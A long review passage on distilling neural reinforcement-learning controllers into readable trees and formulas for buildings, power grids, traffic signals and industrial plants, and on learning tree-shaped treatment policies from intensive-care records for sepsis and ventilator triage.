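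Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison (2019), in *Experimental application of classification learning to generate simplified model predictive controls*, heated a shared office for five weeks in March and April. The planner used 23% less heating energy than conventional control in similar weather. The extracted rules took fewer than 50 lines of code and kept 95% of that saving. Bursill and colleagues call this a single favourable case and say larger trials are needed.

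Razzano and colleagues summarise a larger study in 27 rooms of an institutional building, probably *Multi-zone field study of rule extraction control* (Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison, 2020). In the cooling season the planner saved 42% and the rules 27%, but in the heating season the planner saved 18% and the rules 33%. The rules are a simplified copy of the planner and are unlikely to outperform it by that much, so differences in weather or between rooms may explain much of the gap in both seasons.

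Trials in a few rooms can also overstate savings, because heat passes between the controlled rooms and their neighbours (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026, *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*). If a new controller keeps one office cooler, the offices next door lose heat to it and their radiators use more energy, which the trial doesn't count. The 23% saving in the shared office could be too high for this reason. The finding that the rules kept 95% of the saving is probably more reliable, because the planner and the rules ran in the same office and would have gained heat from its neighbours in much the same way.

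## Trees for power grids, traffic signals and industrial plants

Poor control of a power grid can black out a city, a more serious result than the discomfort or wasted energy caused by poor heating control. Trees are also harder to use for grids, road junctions and industrial plants because the right action often depends on a combination of measurements, such as how fast a voltage is falling or which of two queues is longer. An ordinary split tests only one measurement. Researchers have therefore put weighted sums into the splits or leaves, and some have replaced the tree with a short formula.

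### Disconnecting customers after a grid fault

A short circuit or the loss of a power line can make the voltage sag across part of a grid, and the disturbance can spread if the voltage doesn't recover quickly. Under-voltage load shedding disconnects some customers so that the voltage recovers for everyone else. Automatic relays normally do this by fixed rules. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) argue in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these rules can't adapt to changing grid conditions. In their simulations, a neural controller acted sooner and more effectively than the usual relay.

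The neural controller gives dispatchers, who run the grid, no reason for cutting off a district. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes distilling it into a tree that they can inspect. Wuhan University's *Deep reinforcement learning emergency control strategy extraction method for power system* (2022), a patent application for the same kind of tree, sets out the steps:

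1. Build each observation from measurements at several recent moments, and train a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of every action.
2. Run the network in chosen fault scenarios and record its decisions.
3. Fit trees with weighted-sum splits to the records, using various settings.
4. Score each tree on fidelity, control performance and complexity, and pick the one that suits the application.

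An oblique (weighted-sum) split asks whether

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \le c$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the cut-off $c$ come from training.

Suppose a relay records the voltage now, $v_t$, and half a second ago, $v_{t-1}$, both as fractions of the normal level. If the voltage keeps changing at the same rate, it will be $2v_t - v_{t-1}$ in another half second. A sensible rule is to shed load when that forecast is at most 0.85, which is one oblique split with weights of 2 and −1. The relay sheds load if the voltage has fallen from 0.95 to 0.89, because the forecast is 0.83, but not if the voltage has been steady at 0.89.

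A plain tree needs a different cut-off on the current voltage for each earlier voltage. As the earlier voltage goes from 0.80 to 1.00, the right cut-off rises from 0.825 to 0.925. To stay within 0.005 of it, the tree needs ten fixed cut-offs, with nine splits to choose among them and ten to apply them. That makes 19 splits instead of one, and a third input that mattered as much would raise the total to several hundred.

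Good weights are harder to find than good cut-offs. With 200 examples and ten inputs, a plain search has at most 1,990 splits to try, while weighted sums can divide the same examples in more than 10¹⁶ ways. A weighted oblique tree therefore improves its weights gradually, as differentiable trees do, by letting each example count partly on both sides of a split during the search. The load-shedding tree scores a split by its information gain ratio:

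$$\frac{H(\text{actions}) - H(\text{actions} \mid \text{split})}{H(\text{split})}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. The numerator is how much the split reduces the entropy of the teacher's actions, and the denominator depends on how evenly the split divides the examples.

The resulting tree performed better than the neural network, an ordinary weighted oblique tree and a plain tree. The same paper calls the tree's performance "comparable" to the network's, so its lead was probably small. The patent application uses a standard simulated grid with 39 buses (connection points), and no known report describes such a tree shedding load on a real grid. In 2026, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University and the State Grid Corporation of China were still training neural policies for the job in *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control*.

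### What a weighted sum costs the reader

The split in the example is easy to read because the sum is a forecast of the voltage. A learned split rarely has such a clear meaning. If the tree observes 39 voltages at five recent moments, each split can have 195 weights, so a tree with only seven splits can have 1,365. A dispatcher can calculate the sum but can't easily say why it should matter. Engineers can force most of the weights to zero, but the tree usually loses some accuracy.

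Oblique splits also make it harder to check a tree leaf by leaf, as An and colleagues did for heating. The conditions leading to a leaf no longer limit each input separately, so the checking program has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the worst case in each leaf.

An engineer who knows which combination of inputs matters can calculate it and give it to a plain tree as an extra input. With the forecast voltage as an input, the load-shedding rule needs one plain split. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* does this for a pole-balancing task, so that its plain tree can represent slanted boundaries.

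### Rerouting power with 100 leaves

Grid operators can often relieve an overloaded line without disconnecting anyone. Inside a substation, they switch a line or generator from one busbar (a shared conductor) to another, which changes the paths the power takes. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to choose among 219 such switching actions on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines.

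The tree, which has 100 leaves and plain splits, was fitted to the neural network's decisions, recorded only when at least one power line was above 85% of its limit. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. In 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks each, doing nothing kept the grid running to the end in 3 episodes, the neural network in 37 and the tree in 59.

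Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the teacher network was only partly trained and could pick a poor action by chance when several had similar probabilities, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. They report no run in which the network always took its most probable action, so some or all of the tree's gain over the network might come from removing the randomness.

A random forest of 100 trees also finished 59 episodes, although it agreed with the network in only 63.3% of states. The forest and the single tree probably both succeeded by repeating a few useful switches. One leaf near the top of the single tree covers 89.6% of the examples and always reconfigures the same substation. The study has no baseline that makes that switch whenever a line is overloaded, and such a rule might do nearly as well.

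The tree mostly tests which busbar each element is on, whereas the network relies mostly on how heavily the lines are loaded. Operators also think in terms of busbars, but the same arrangement can occur with very different power flows, which the tree may not distinguish. In one episode, the tree completed the three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

The tree offered no speed advantage. Each five-minute step took about 3.0 milliseconds to simulate with the tree and 3.1 with the network, so the simulator took up nearly all of that time.

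### A wind farm that reacts to prices

A wind farm sells its forecast output a day ahead and later pays or receives an imbalance price for any difference. In Belgium this price is settled every 15 minutes, and the farm knows it only afterwards. When the grid has too much power, the price can turn negative, and a farm that cuts its output then saves money and helps the grid. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural controller to make these cuts, using measurements from Norther, a 370-megawatt offshore farm, and distilled it into several readable forms.

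Besides plain trees, they used additive models, which have one curve per input and one heat map per pair of inputs and add up the values read off them. The curves come from boosted trees, which the reader does not see. The table gives the average cost over six months that the controllers had not trained on.

| Controller | Cost (€ per MW of capacity per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 |
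| Price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 |
| Tree, depth 2 | 1.21 |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.75 |
| Additive model, revised with experts | 0.58 |
| Additive model, all terms | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.21 |

A tree with at most eight leaves halved costs compared with the usual price rule. But the €0.54 gap between that tree and the network would come to about €7 million a year for a farm of Norther's size. Bruninx and colleagues did not try trees deeper than three questions, so a slightly larger tree might have closed some of the gap.

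The revised model costs more than the full one because the team removed effects that a market expert couldn't justify to the grid operator. For example, the full model raised output whenever the farm had already produced more than it sold in the current 15 minutes. That makes sense if the farm is following a plan, but the surplus can also come from a bad forecast, and then raising output would continue the error regardless of what the grid needed. The revised model considers the surplus only together with the forecast error.

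They also weighted each training example by how much more the network had earned than the price rule, which cut the revised model's cost from 0.63 to 0.58. VIPER's weighting is similar but uses estimated values instead of money.

The plotted curves showed that the controller unexpectedly cut output more sharply at prices between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour than at prices further below zero. Bruninx and colleagues found in the records that a price in that range was more likely to still be negative at settlement. They suggest that rival farms with simple price rules have not yet reacted at that level. Nobody has run any of these controllers on the farm.

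### What a traffic signal must do

A signal controller repeatedly chooses a phase, a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. A fixed-time plan repeats the same sequence regardless of traffic. Actuated signals, which are common, respond to vehicles that sensors detect.

Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, list two hard constraints on traffic signals. Conflicting movements must never have a green light at the same time, and a yellow light of a set length must come between green and red. Neither requires a readable controller, because the surrounding software can remove illegal choices and insert the yellow light. Transport agencies are liable for drivers' safety, however, so they want controllers that their staff can interpret and regulate. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalisable and Explainable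 Traffic Signal Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe signal control as a government-regulated public service that needs transparent decisions.

Ault and colleagues' traffic signal controller gives every phase a score $g$ and turns the highest-scoring phase green. They call the score regulatable if, for each measurement $s_i$, the derivative $\partial g/\partial s_i$ exists and never changes sign. Lengthening a given queue then always moves a phase's score in the same direction, so an engineer can explain a change of lights by pointing to the queue that grew. If a left-turn lane is too short for its usual queue, the engineer can raise the weight on that queue. When the scores are linear, comparing two phases is an oblique split on the difference between their scores.

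The formula was meant to learn while it controlled a junction. Distilling a finished network would have left the network in charge throughout training, which an agency would not accept on a real street. Learning the formula directly by Q-learning failed even in light traffic. Instead, the formula controlled the lights while learning to imitate the choices of a neural network trained alongside it.

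In a simulation of a real junction with recorded traffic, the controller cut delay by up to 19.4% compared with actuated signals. Earlier studies had reported cuts of up to 73%, but compared with fixed-time plans, which are easier to beat.

### Trees and formulas copied from signal controllers

In *Extracting Decision Tree from Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2021) distilled a small neural network with 1,419 parameters into a tree for one simulated junction with four phases. A tree of depth five had 190 parameters. Shallower trees were easier to understand but less accurate. The team refers to VIPER, but its algorithm is plain behaviour cloning.

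The inputs are poorly suited to a tree. The controller divides the last 150 metres of road into cells and records a 1 for each cell that contains a car. Comparing two queues requires adding up cells, but a plain split can only test whether one particular cell contains a car, which is a rough substitute for the length of the queue.

*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses scoring formulas instead of trees. A language model proposes a formula, and a review step checks, among other things, that more traffic never lowers a phase's score. A search then fits a constant for each phase at each junction to match the neural teacher's choices. The new formula replaces the previous one only if it scores better on a combined measure of fidelity and travel time. The team tested formulas copied from five neural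 controllers on seven simulated road networks with five traffic patterns each. EcoLight, one of the five, appears twice because its own version can only keep the current phase or move to the next.

| Teacher | Agreement with teacher | Average travel time against teacher | Cases no worse than teacher, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 71% | 11.5% shorter | 17 |
| FRAP | 63% | 11.8% shorter | 24 |
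| MPLight | 73% | 0.5% shorter | 21 |
| TinyLight | 64% | 8.4% longer | 21 |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 84% | 18.1% longer | 15 |
| EcoLight, student may pick any phase | 48% | 22.7% shorter | 30 |

The most faithful student had the worst travel times, and the least faithful had the best. Xie and colleagues attribute the worst result to switching errors that build up. Most decisions in the keep-or-switch version are probably to keep the current phase, so a student can often agree with its teacher and still switch at the wrong moments. The student in the last row could choose phases that its teacher couldn't, which probably explains much of its gain.

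Results varied widely around the averages. The CoLight copies were worse than their teachers in 18 of 35 cases, so a few large gains must account for the good average. The search also measured travel time on the same traffic as the comparison, which favours the formulas. The tests on new traffic patterns are more reliable. In those tests, the copies of MPLight, which had matched it closely before, did no worse than it in only 55 of 140 cases.

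In another experiment, rewarding the search only for travel time made travel times 12.8% shorter than the teachers', compared with 7.6% shorter when it was rewarded for both travel time and fidelity to the teachers. Rewarding fidelity alone made them 14.1% longer. Copying the teachers' decisions therefore seems to have added little to performance. *SymLight* (2025) uses no teacher and searches directly for a scoring formula light enough to run on existing signal hardware.

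In simulation at one junction in Hangzhou, the average trip took 84.0 seconds with the formula copied from MPLight, 86.0 with the MPLight network itself and 104.0 with MaxPressure, a well-known rule that serves the phase with the biggest difference between the queues before and after the junction. The copied formula refines MaxPressure by adding weight for the most congested movement, a small bonus for keeping the current phase and a constant for each phase. An engineer could find that rule without a neural network, though nobody seems to have tried these particular additions before.

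The formulas that copy FRAP store 47 bytes of numbers, compared with 5,476 for FRAP itself, and need about 80 arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 183,676. These reductions could matter for cheap roadside equipment, although the byte counts exclude the program itself.

Some trees are used only for inspection. *MARLens* (2024) fits regression trees to a group of neural signal controllers to show which measurements lead to each action, while the networks still control the signals. No known report describes a real junction controlled by a tree or formula distilled from a neural network.

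### Ships and reactors

Many industrial controllers output a number, such as a motor's force or the opening of a valve. A regression tree can output only as many values as it has leaves, so its output jumps whenever the state crosses a cut-off. In the pole-balancing study, the network holds the pole still, while the tree rocks it back and forth within a small range and the force keeps changing direction. On a real machine, this chattering could wear out the motor.

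A linear model tree reduces the jumps by putting a formula in each leaf. In leaf $\ell$ the output is

$$u = A_\ell x + b_\ell$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $u$ the list of control outputs, and $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are numbers fitted to the examples in that leaf. The output then changes smoothly inside a leaf and jumps only at the edges.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) trains a tree to imitate a neural network that steers a simulated ship to its berth using five control inputs. The tree failed about 3% more often than the network. Its outputs were close to the network's near the berth and noisier far from the harbour. The test seems to count any contact with the harbour as a failure, although a ship can usually bump the quay gently without harm.

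The tree has 681 leaves at depths of 5 to 15. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) acknowledges that nobody could follow the whole tree. With ten inputs, each leaf would hold 55 numbers and the tree about 37,000. A reader can still look up the leaf that applies at a given moment and see how strongly each measurement affects each control, which helps explain a single manoeuvre.

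Chemical plants often already have a readable controller. Operators run a batch by a recipe, a fixed series of stages with simple linear controllers. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, keep the recipe and use reinforcement learning only to tune its parameters, so there is no neural network to distill. In a simulation of an industrial polymerisation reactor, the tuned recipe performed nearly as well as optimal controllers, and tuning it took much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning.

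### Storing a proven controller as a diagram

Formal synthesis computes a controller from a mathematical model of the system by finding actions that meet a specification, such as never leaving a safe region. The result is a table that can list millions of states. Engineers then fit a decision tree to the table to make it smaller and easier to read. A single error could break the guarantee that the controller meets the specification, so they keep splitting the tree until it gives an allowed action for every listed state.

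Such trees often contain duplicate subtrees. Suppose a boiler should run when at least five of ten rooms are cold. A tree that checks the rooms one at a time has separate branches for "first cold, second warm" and "first warm, second cold", although the remaining questions are identical. The full tree contains 461 tests. A decision diagram needs 30, because branches like these can lead to the same next question.

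Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, convert trees into diagrams of this kind. They collect all the tests in the tree, put them in one fixed order and merge identical parts. They then try other orders and delete impossible branches, such as one where the temperature is both at most 19 and above 20. The table compares the number of tests for some of their 25 controllers.

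| Controller | States | Tests in the tree | Tests in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,648 | 344 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,286 | 2,350 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 493 | 476 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,169 | 3,158 |
| Planning puzzle with exploding blocks | 76,741 | 2,490 | 3,635 |

The diagrams are 16% smaller than the trees on average, but only about 4% smaller if the heating controller is excluded. Eight diagrams are smaller than their trees and eight are the same size. The other nine are larger, because a fixed order of tests can make a diagram include tests that a tree would skip. Diagrams therefore help mainly when a system has many similar parts, such as rooms.

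In early experiments, weighted-sum tests made the diagrams larger because fewer parts could be shared. Two branches can merge only if they contain exactly the same tests, and two weighted sums are rarely identical.

For states missing from the table, the last step of the conversion picks whatever actions make the diagram smallest. The guarantee doesn't cover those states, and they may never occur in the model. In a real plant, however, a faulty sensor could report one, and the diagram would then return an action chosen only to reduce its size.

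## Learning tree-shaped treatment policies from intensive-care records

Researchers learn treatment policies from hospital records because they can't let a half-trained tree fail on patients, as engineers can on a simulated power grid. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail, and the low blood pressure that often comes with it.

### Choosing doses every four hours

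Besides antibiotics, doctors give septic patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Both carry risks, and the evidence on how to balance them conflicts. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites one study that favours earlier use of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, and another that favours giving plenty of fluid first.

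Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, treated sepsis care as a control problem. They took 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, with 48 measurements per step. The action at each step was either no dose or one of four dose levels for each of two treatments, which gives 25 combinations.

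The reward was 15 points if the patient survived and −15 if not, plus a smaller amount at every step:

$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}\} - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

The SOFA score rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. A one-unit fall in lactate earns 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point fall in the SOFA score. The formula also treats a rise in lactate from 1 to 2, which is still close to normal, like a rise from 8 to 9. A doctor could dispute both choices, but couldn't tell from the trained network how they affected its doses.

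For patients with SOFA scores from 5 to 15, deaths were lowest when the doctors' doses matched the network's. This did not hold for scores above 15. Raghu and colleagues had few records of such patients and advise against relying on the policy for them, although dosing probably matters most for these patients.

The AI Clinician, a related policy that Komorowski and others published in 2018, sorted recorded patient states into clusters and calculated the best combination of doses for each. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) later reused its code and clustering. A table of clusters is simpler than a neural network but not much easier to read. A patient belongs to the nearest cluster across dozens of measurements at once, so a doctor can't say which change would move the patient into another cluster. In a tree, the doctor can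 find the equivalent change by reading the splits.

### Distilling a finished policy

Researchers could train a network like Raghu's and distil it into a tree, but only from the states in the records, because DAgger would require running the tree on patients.

Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* that each of the teacher's decisions is the best one only if the teacher also makes all the later decisions. Suppose the teacher starts a patient on a low dose of vasopressor because it will raise the dose at the first sign of trouble. A small tree may copy the low starting dose but have no split that detects the trouble, in which case a higher starting dose might have been safer.

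The earlier example of distillation that they cite deals with queues and other standard problems in operations research, not with patients.

A distilled tree could still work as a surrogate. Matsson and colleagues point out that Raghu's network recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than doctors gave, and that nobody could tell why. A tree fitted to the network might show which measurements led to those doses. A doctor could then judge whether the network had learned something useful or had been trained on too few such patients.

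### Copying what doctors do

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits a tree directly to doctors' decisions instead of to a learned policy. The tree is meant to describe how doctors decide, not to improve on their decisions, and the method uses no reward. In the intensive-care test, the tree predicted whether doctors would prescribe antibiotics to 4,222 MIMIC-III patients. It used eight readings, including temperature, white blood cell count and blood pressure, over at most six time steps.

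POETREE uses weighted-sum splits during training and grows the tree one split at a time, up to a depth of five. It then keeps only the largest weight in each split so that people can read the tree. After this simplification, accuracy on the antibiotic task fell from 79.9% to about 76%. The tree bases its predictions on fever and abnormal white cell counts, which are textbook signs of infection.

POETREE's predictions were only moderately good. Its AUROC was 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. A recurrent neural network scored 0.67, and a tree that saw only the current readings scored 0.50.

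Matsson and colleagues went further and turned the description into a policy. They used 11,482 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, the same grid of 25 dose combinations, and the first 24 hours of treatment in four-hour steps. The 20 input variables included age, blood pressure, lactate and the previous doses. Each tree could be at most nine questions deep, and each leaf had to hold at least 1% of the examples, so no tree could have more than 100 leaves.

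The simplest version of the policy always picks the treatment that doctors chose most often in each leaf. A looser version keeps the $k$ most common treatments. If doctors in one leaf gave no drugs 50% of the time, a little fluid 30% of the time and something else 20% of the time, then with $k=2$ the policy gives no drugs in 62.5% of cases and a little fluid in 37.5%. In practice a doctor would choose between the two. A third version picks whichever of the $k$ treatments had the best average outcome in that leaf.

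Their reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death, so their scores convert directly into survival rates:

| Policy | Estimated survival | Patients the estimate effectively rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 85.8% | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment in the leaf | 87.1% | 64 |
| One of the three most common | 87.6% | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 92.7% | 7 |
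| Deep Q-network | 94.7% | 2 |
| Random doses | 99.0% | 2 |

Random doses scored best, which can't be right. These estimates give most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, so an unusual policy's score can depend on one or two people. The only believable gains in the table are the small ones near the top, of one or two percentage points. Even there, estimates for the single most common treatment varied widely across 50 repeated splits of the data, with the middle half between 83% and 91%.

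The argument for such a policy is that it pools the experience of many doctors and reduces arbitrary differences in how they treat patients. But if most doctors make the same mistake, the tree will make that mistake standard. Matsson and colleagues also assume that when doctors treat patients in the same leaf differently, they do so out of habit, not because of something they saw at the bedside that isn't in the records.

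### Learning a small policy directly

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view of disagreement and concentrate on the cases where it occurs. They studied 15,653 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure in MIMIC-III, in steps of one hour, and reduced the choice to four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn how similar two patients are, by giving more weight to the measurements that best predict the doctors' choices.
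2. Look for moments when doctors gave at least 20 similar patients one treatment and at least 20 others a different one.
3. Group these moments into regions of similar patients.
4. Use the records to calculate how patients move between regions under each action, and find the best action for each region.

This reduced 102,844 recorded moments to 19 regions, and outside them the policy follows usual practice. With so few regions, the best action can be calculated exactly, without a neural network. The estimated results were better than current practice for all three rewards the team tried (blood pressure, the risk of death, and survival), and each estimate had an effective sample size of more than 700 patients.

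The result is a table with 19 rows, not a tree. Doctors can look at the average patient in each region, but there are no cut-offs for deciding which region a new patient belongs to. Zhang and colleagues hope the recommendations could become guidelines that need no computer at the bedside. That would still require a rule for recognising the regions, and a small tree would be a natural way to write one.

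Grand-Clément and colleagues do learn trees, for a harsher decision: who gets a ventilator when there aren't enough. Their records cover 807 COVID-19 patients whom doctors put on ventilators at three Montefiore hospitals in the Bronx between March and May 2020. Doctors decide when a patient first needs the machine, and again after 48 and 120 hours. The method works backwards, which avoids the problem with distillation:

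1. Fit a small tree for the decision at 120 hours, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost in each leaf.
2. Calculate what each patient state costs if doctors follow that tree.
3. Use those costs to fit the tree for 48 hours, and then repeat for the first decision.

Each earlier tree therefore accounts for the simple trees that will follow it. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best trees. When it fits a tree, the earlier decisions that affect which patients are still on ventilators haven't been chosen, so it gives every possible state equal weight, however rare.

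### A rule short enough to question

The tree that uses only the SOFA score is simple enough to state in full. It applies only when the hospital has run out of ventilators:

- When a patient first needs a ventilator, is the SOFA score 11 or more?
  - If yes, don't give one.
  - If no, give one when available.
- After 48 hours and again after 120 hours, is the score 10 or more?
  - If yes, another patient who needs the ventilator can take it.
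  - If no, keep the patient on it.

In the simulation with 180 ventilators, an average of 574.1 patients died under this rule, compared with 582.9 under New York State's official guidelines and 585.3 under first come, first served. With enough ventilators for everyone, 543 of the 807 patients died, so the shortage caused about 31 extra deaths under the rule and about 40 under the official guidelines. A more complex policy with no limit on its form averaged 568.5 deaths, so the simple rule achieved about 60% of that policy's improvement over the official guidelines.

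These figures assume that 99% of patients without a ventilator die, and the simulated patients came from the same 807 records that the team used to fit the rule. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so no doctor has had to apply the rule.

A doctor can question why the rule ignores whether a patient is getting better. It treats someone whose score has fallen from 14 to 10 the same as someone whose score has risen from 6 to 10, whereas the official guidelines take the trend into account. The rule also becomes stricter over time, even though patients tend to have worse scores after two days on a ventilator. The average score was 3.7 at the start, 6.3 after 48 hours and 5.9 after 120. Grand-Clément and colleagues themselves suspect that 48 and 120 hours, which come from the official guidelines, are the wrong times to reassess COVID-19 patients.

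The costs behind the rule are also open to challenge. The cost is 100 for a death on a ventilator and 1 for a survival, and both rise by 10% with each further period on the machine. The cost is only 67 for the death of a patient who was refused a ventilator, and an ethicist might well object to that number. The team reports that the results hardly changed over a wide range of cost settings.

Adding age to the inputs made the simulated results worse, and adding other illnesses made little difference. Excluding people by age or by conditions such as diabetes could add to existing inequalities, and it would not have saved more lives in these simulations. The extra inputs may have failed to help only because 807 patients are too few to estimate their effects.

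### How much of the past a tree needs

A doctor's decision depends on what has already happened to the patient, but an ordinary tree has no memory. Matsson and colleagues therefore give the tree the previous doses. Zhang and colleagues include past treatments in the measurements. They also split any region that patients often leave and re-enter within three hours, because otherwise the model could learn to "freeze time" and put off a death forever. In POETREE, each leaf outputs an action and a short list of numbers that shift the cut-offs at the next step. For example, the temperature at which the tree expects antibiotics depends on whether the patient already seemed likely to have an infection.

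*How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on four medical decisions, including the choice among 25 dose combinations for 20,932 patients with sepsis. The table shows each model's AUROC, as a percentage, for predicting the doctors' choices.

| Model and inputs | Sepsis score |
|---|---|
| Plain tree, current readings only | 78.2 |
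| Plain tree, last treatment only | 90.6 |
| Plain tree, both | 92.1 |
| Plain tree, both plus totals over the whole stay | 92.3 |
| POETREE's tree with memory | 77.0 |
| Recurrent neural network | 95.7 |

A plain tree with a few well-chosen summaries easily beat the tree that learned its own memory, and was still fully readable. But the measure can be misleading because doctors often continue the same treatment. A model that only repeats the last treatment scores 90.6 without explaining any decision. That model did worst at the start of treatment and for patients whose condition was changing fast, which is when a doctor would most want advice.

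Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that this need for history comes partly from restricting policies to trees. An unrestricted policy with a complete description of the patient gains nothing from the past. A tree, however, puts different patients into the same leaf, and their past can help tell them apart. In the ventilator rule, a leaf for scores of 10 and above holds both recovering and worsening patients, and yesterday's score would separate them. They also prove that the best tree can depend on the mix of patients at the start, so the best tree for one hospital may not be best for another, even if the disease progresses in the same way at both.

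### What clinicians made of the policies

Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK doctors to rate how well they understood several models, on a scale of ten. A plain tree with no memory scored 9.3, POETREE 8.3, a model that draws boundaries on a map of the patient's likely disease state 7.3, and a recurrent neural network 0.3. The doctors said the trees were closest to how they work, ruling out possibilities one by one, but they had more trouble with the numbers that carry POETREE's memory. The models were about ordering brain scans for possible Alzheimer's disease, not about intensive care, and nobody tested whether the doctors could use them correctly.

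After comments from clinicians, Zhang and colleagues added measurements and limited the model to patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, and the estimated results improved. Some of the recommendations for individual regions looked sensible. In one region, where blood pressure was slightly low but the other readings were unremarkable, doctors tended to give vasopressors, while two of the three learned policies recommended waiting.

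Other recommendations looked doubtful. In a region where patients had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, the policy recommended fluids and vasopressors together, though doctors may hold back on fluids there for fear of fluid in the lungs. For the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the policies recommended no treatment at all, probably because these patients often died whatever doctors did, so the records showed little benefit from treating them. A doctor can easily find this recommendation in a table with 19 rows and see that high mortality isn't a reason to stop treatment.

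The team also read the notes on 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy. The notes recorded plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but not the reasons for particular decisions. Someone who sees that a doctor disagreed with the policy may therefore be unable to learn why from the records.

Some policies that researchers call interpretable give doctors no rules to check in advance. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) combine a neural policy with two other models that can overrule it, and a language model then writes a justification for the chosen treatment. A doctor can judge whether the justification sounds reasonable, but only after the system has chosen a treatment.

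### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with norepinephrine, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find out when to add vasopressin, drawing on records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They trained on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested the resulting rule on the rest, according to a summary by the European intensive-care society (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025).

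Lesnick, who summarised the study for other doctors, gives the main results:

| | Learned rule | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median time from the start of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The rule decides whether and when to start for each patient, and the figures in the table are medians, not cut-offs. About half of its recommendations came at norepinephrine doses above 0.20, so a doctor who always started at 0.20 would not be following it. The medians do show that the rule generally advises starting earlier than current guidelines suggest. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the usual threshold as 0.25 to 0.50.

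Patients whose doctors had acted as the rule recommends had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, equivalent to about 35 deaths per 100 patients if 40 would otherwise die. But these patients may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, calls the benefit higher than expected and advises caution. It cites pooled randomised trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs lowered the risk of death by 5%, or from 40 deaths to 38, with a margin of error that included no benefit. It adds that earlier studies give some reason to think timing matters.

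Lesnick called the study interesting but not a reason to change practice. A critical care director interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

OVISS and the other studies described here used only past records, and none of them treated patients according to its learned policy. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A randomised trial called VASSPR is designed to compare two much simpler rules. Under the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, hospitals start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4,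 measured as the equivalent dose of norepinephrine. Each rule is a tree with one split, and doctors may depart from it for individual patients. The trial can't show whether the learned rule works, but it can test the underlying idea that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives.

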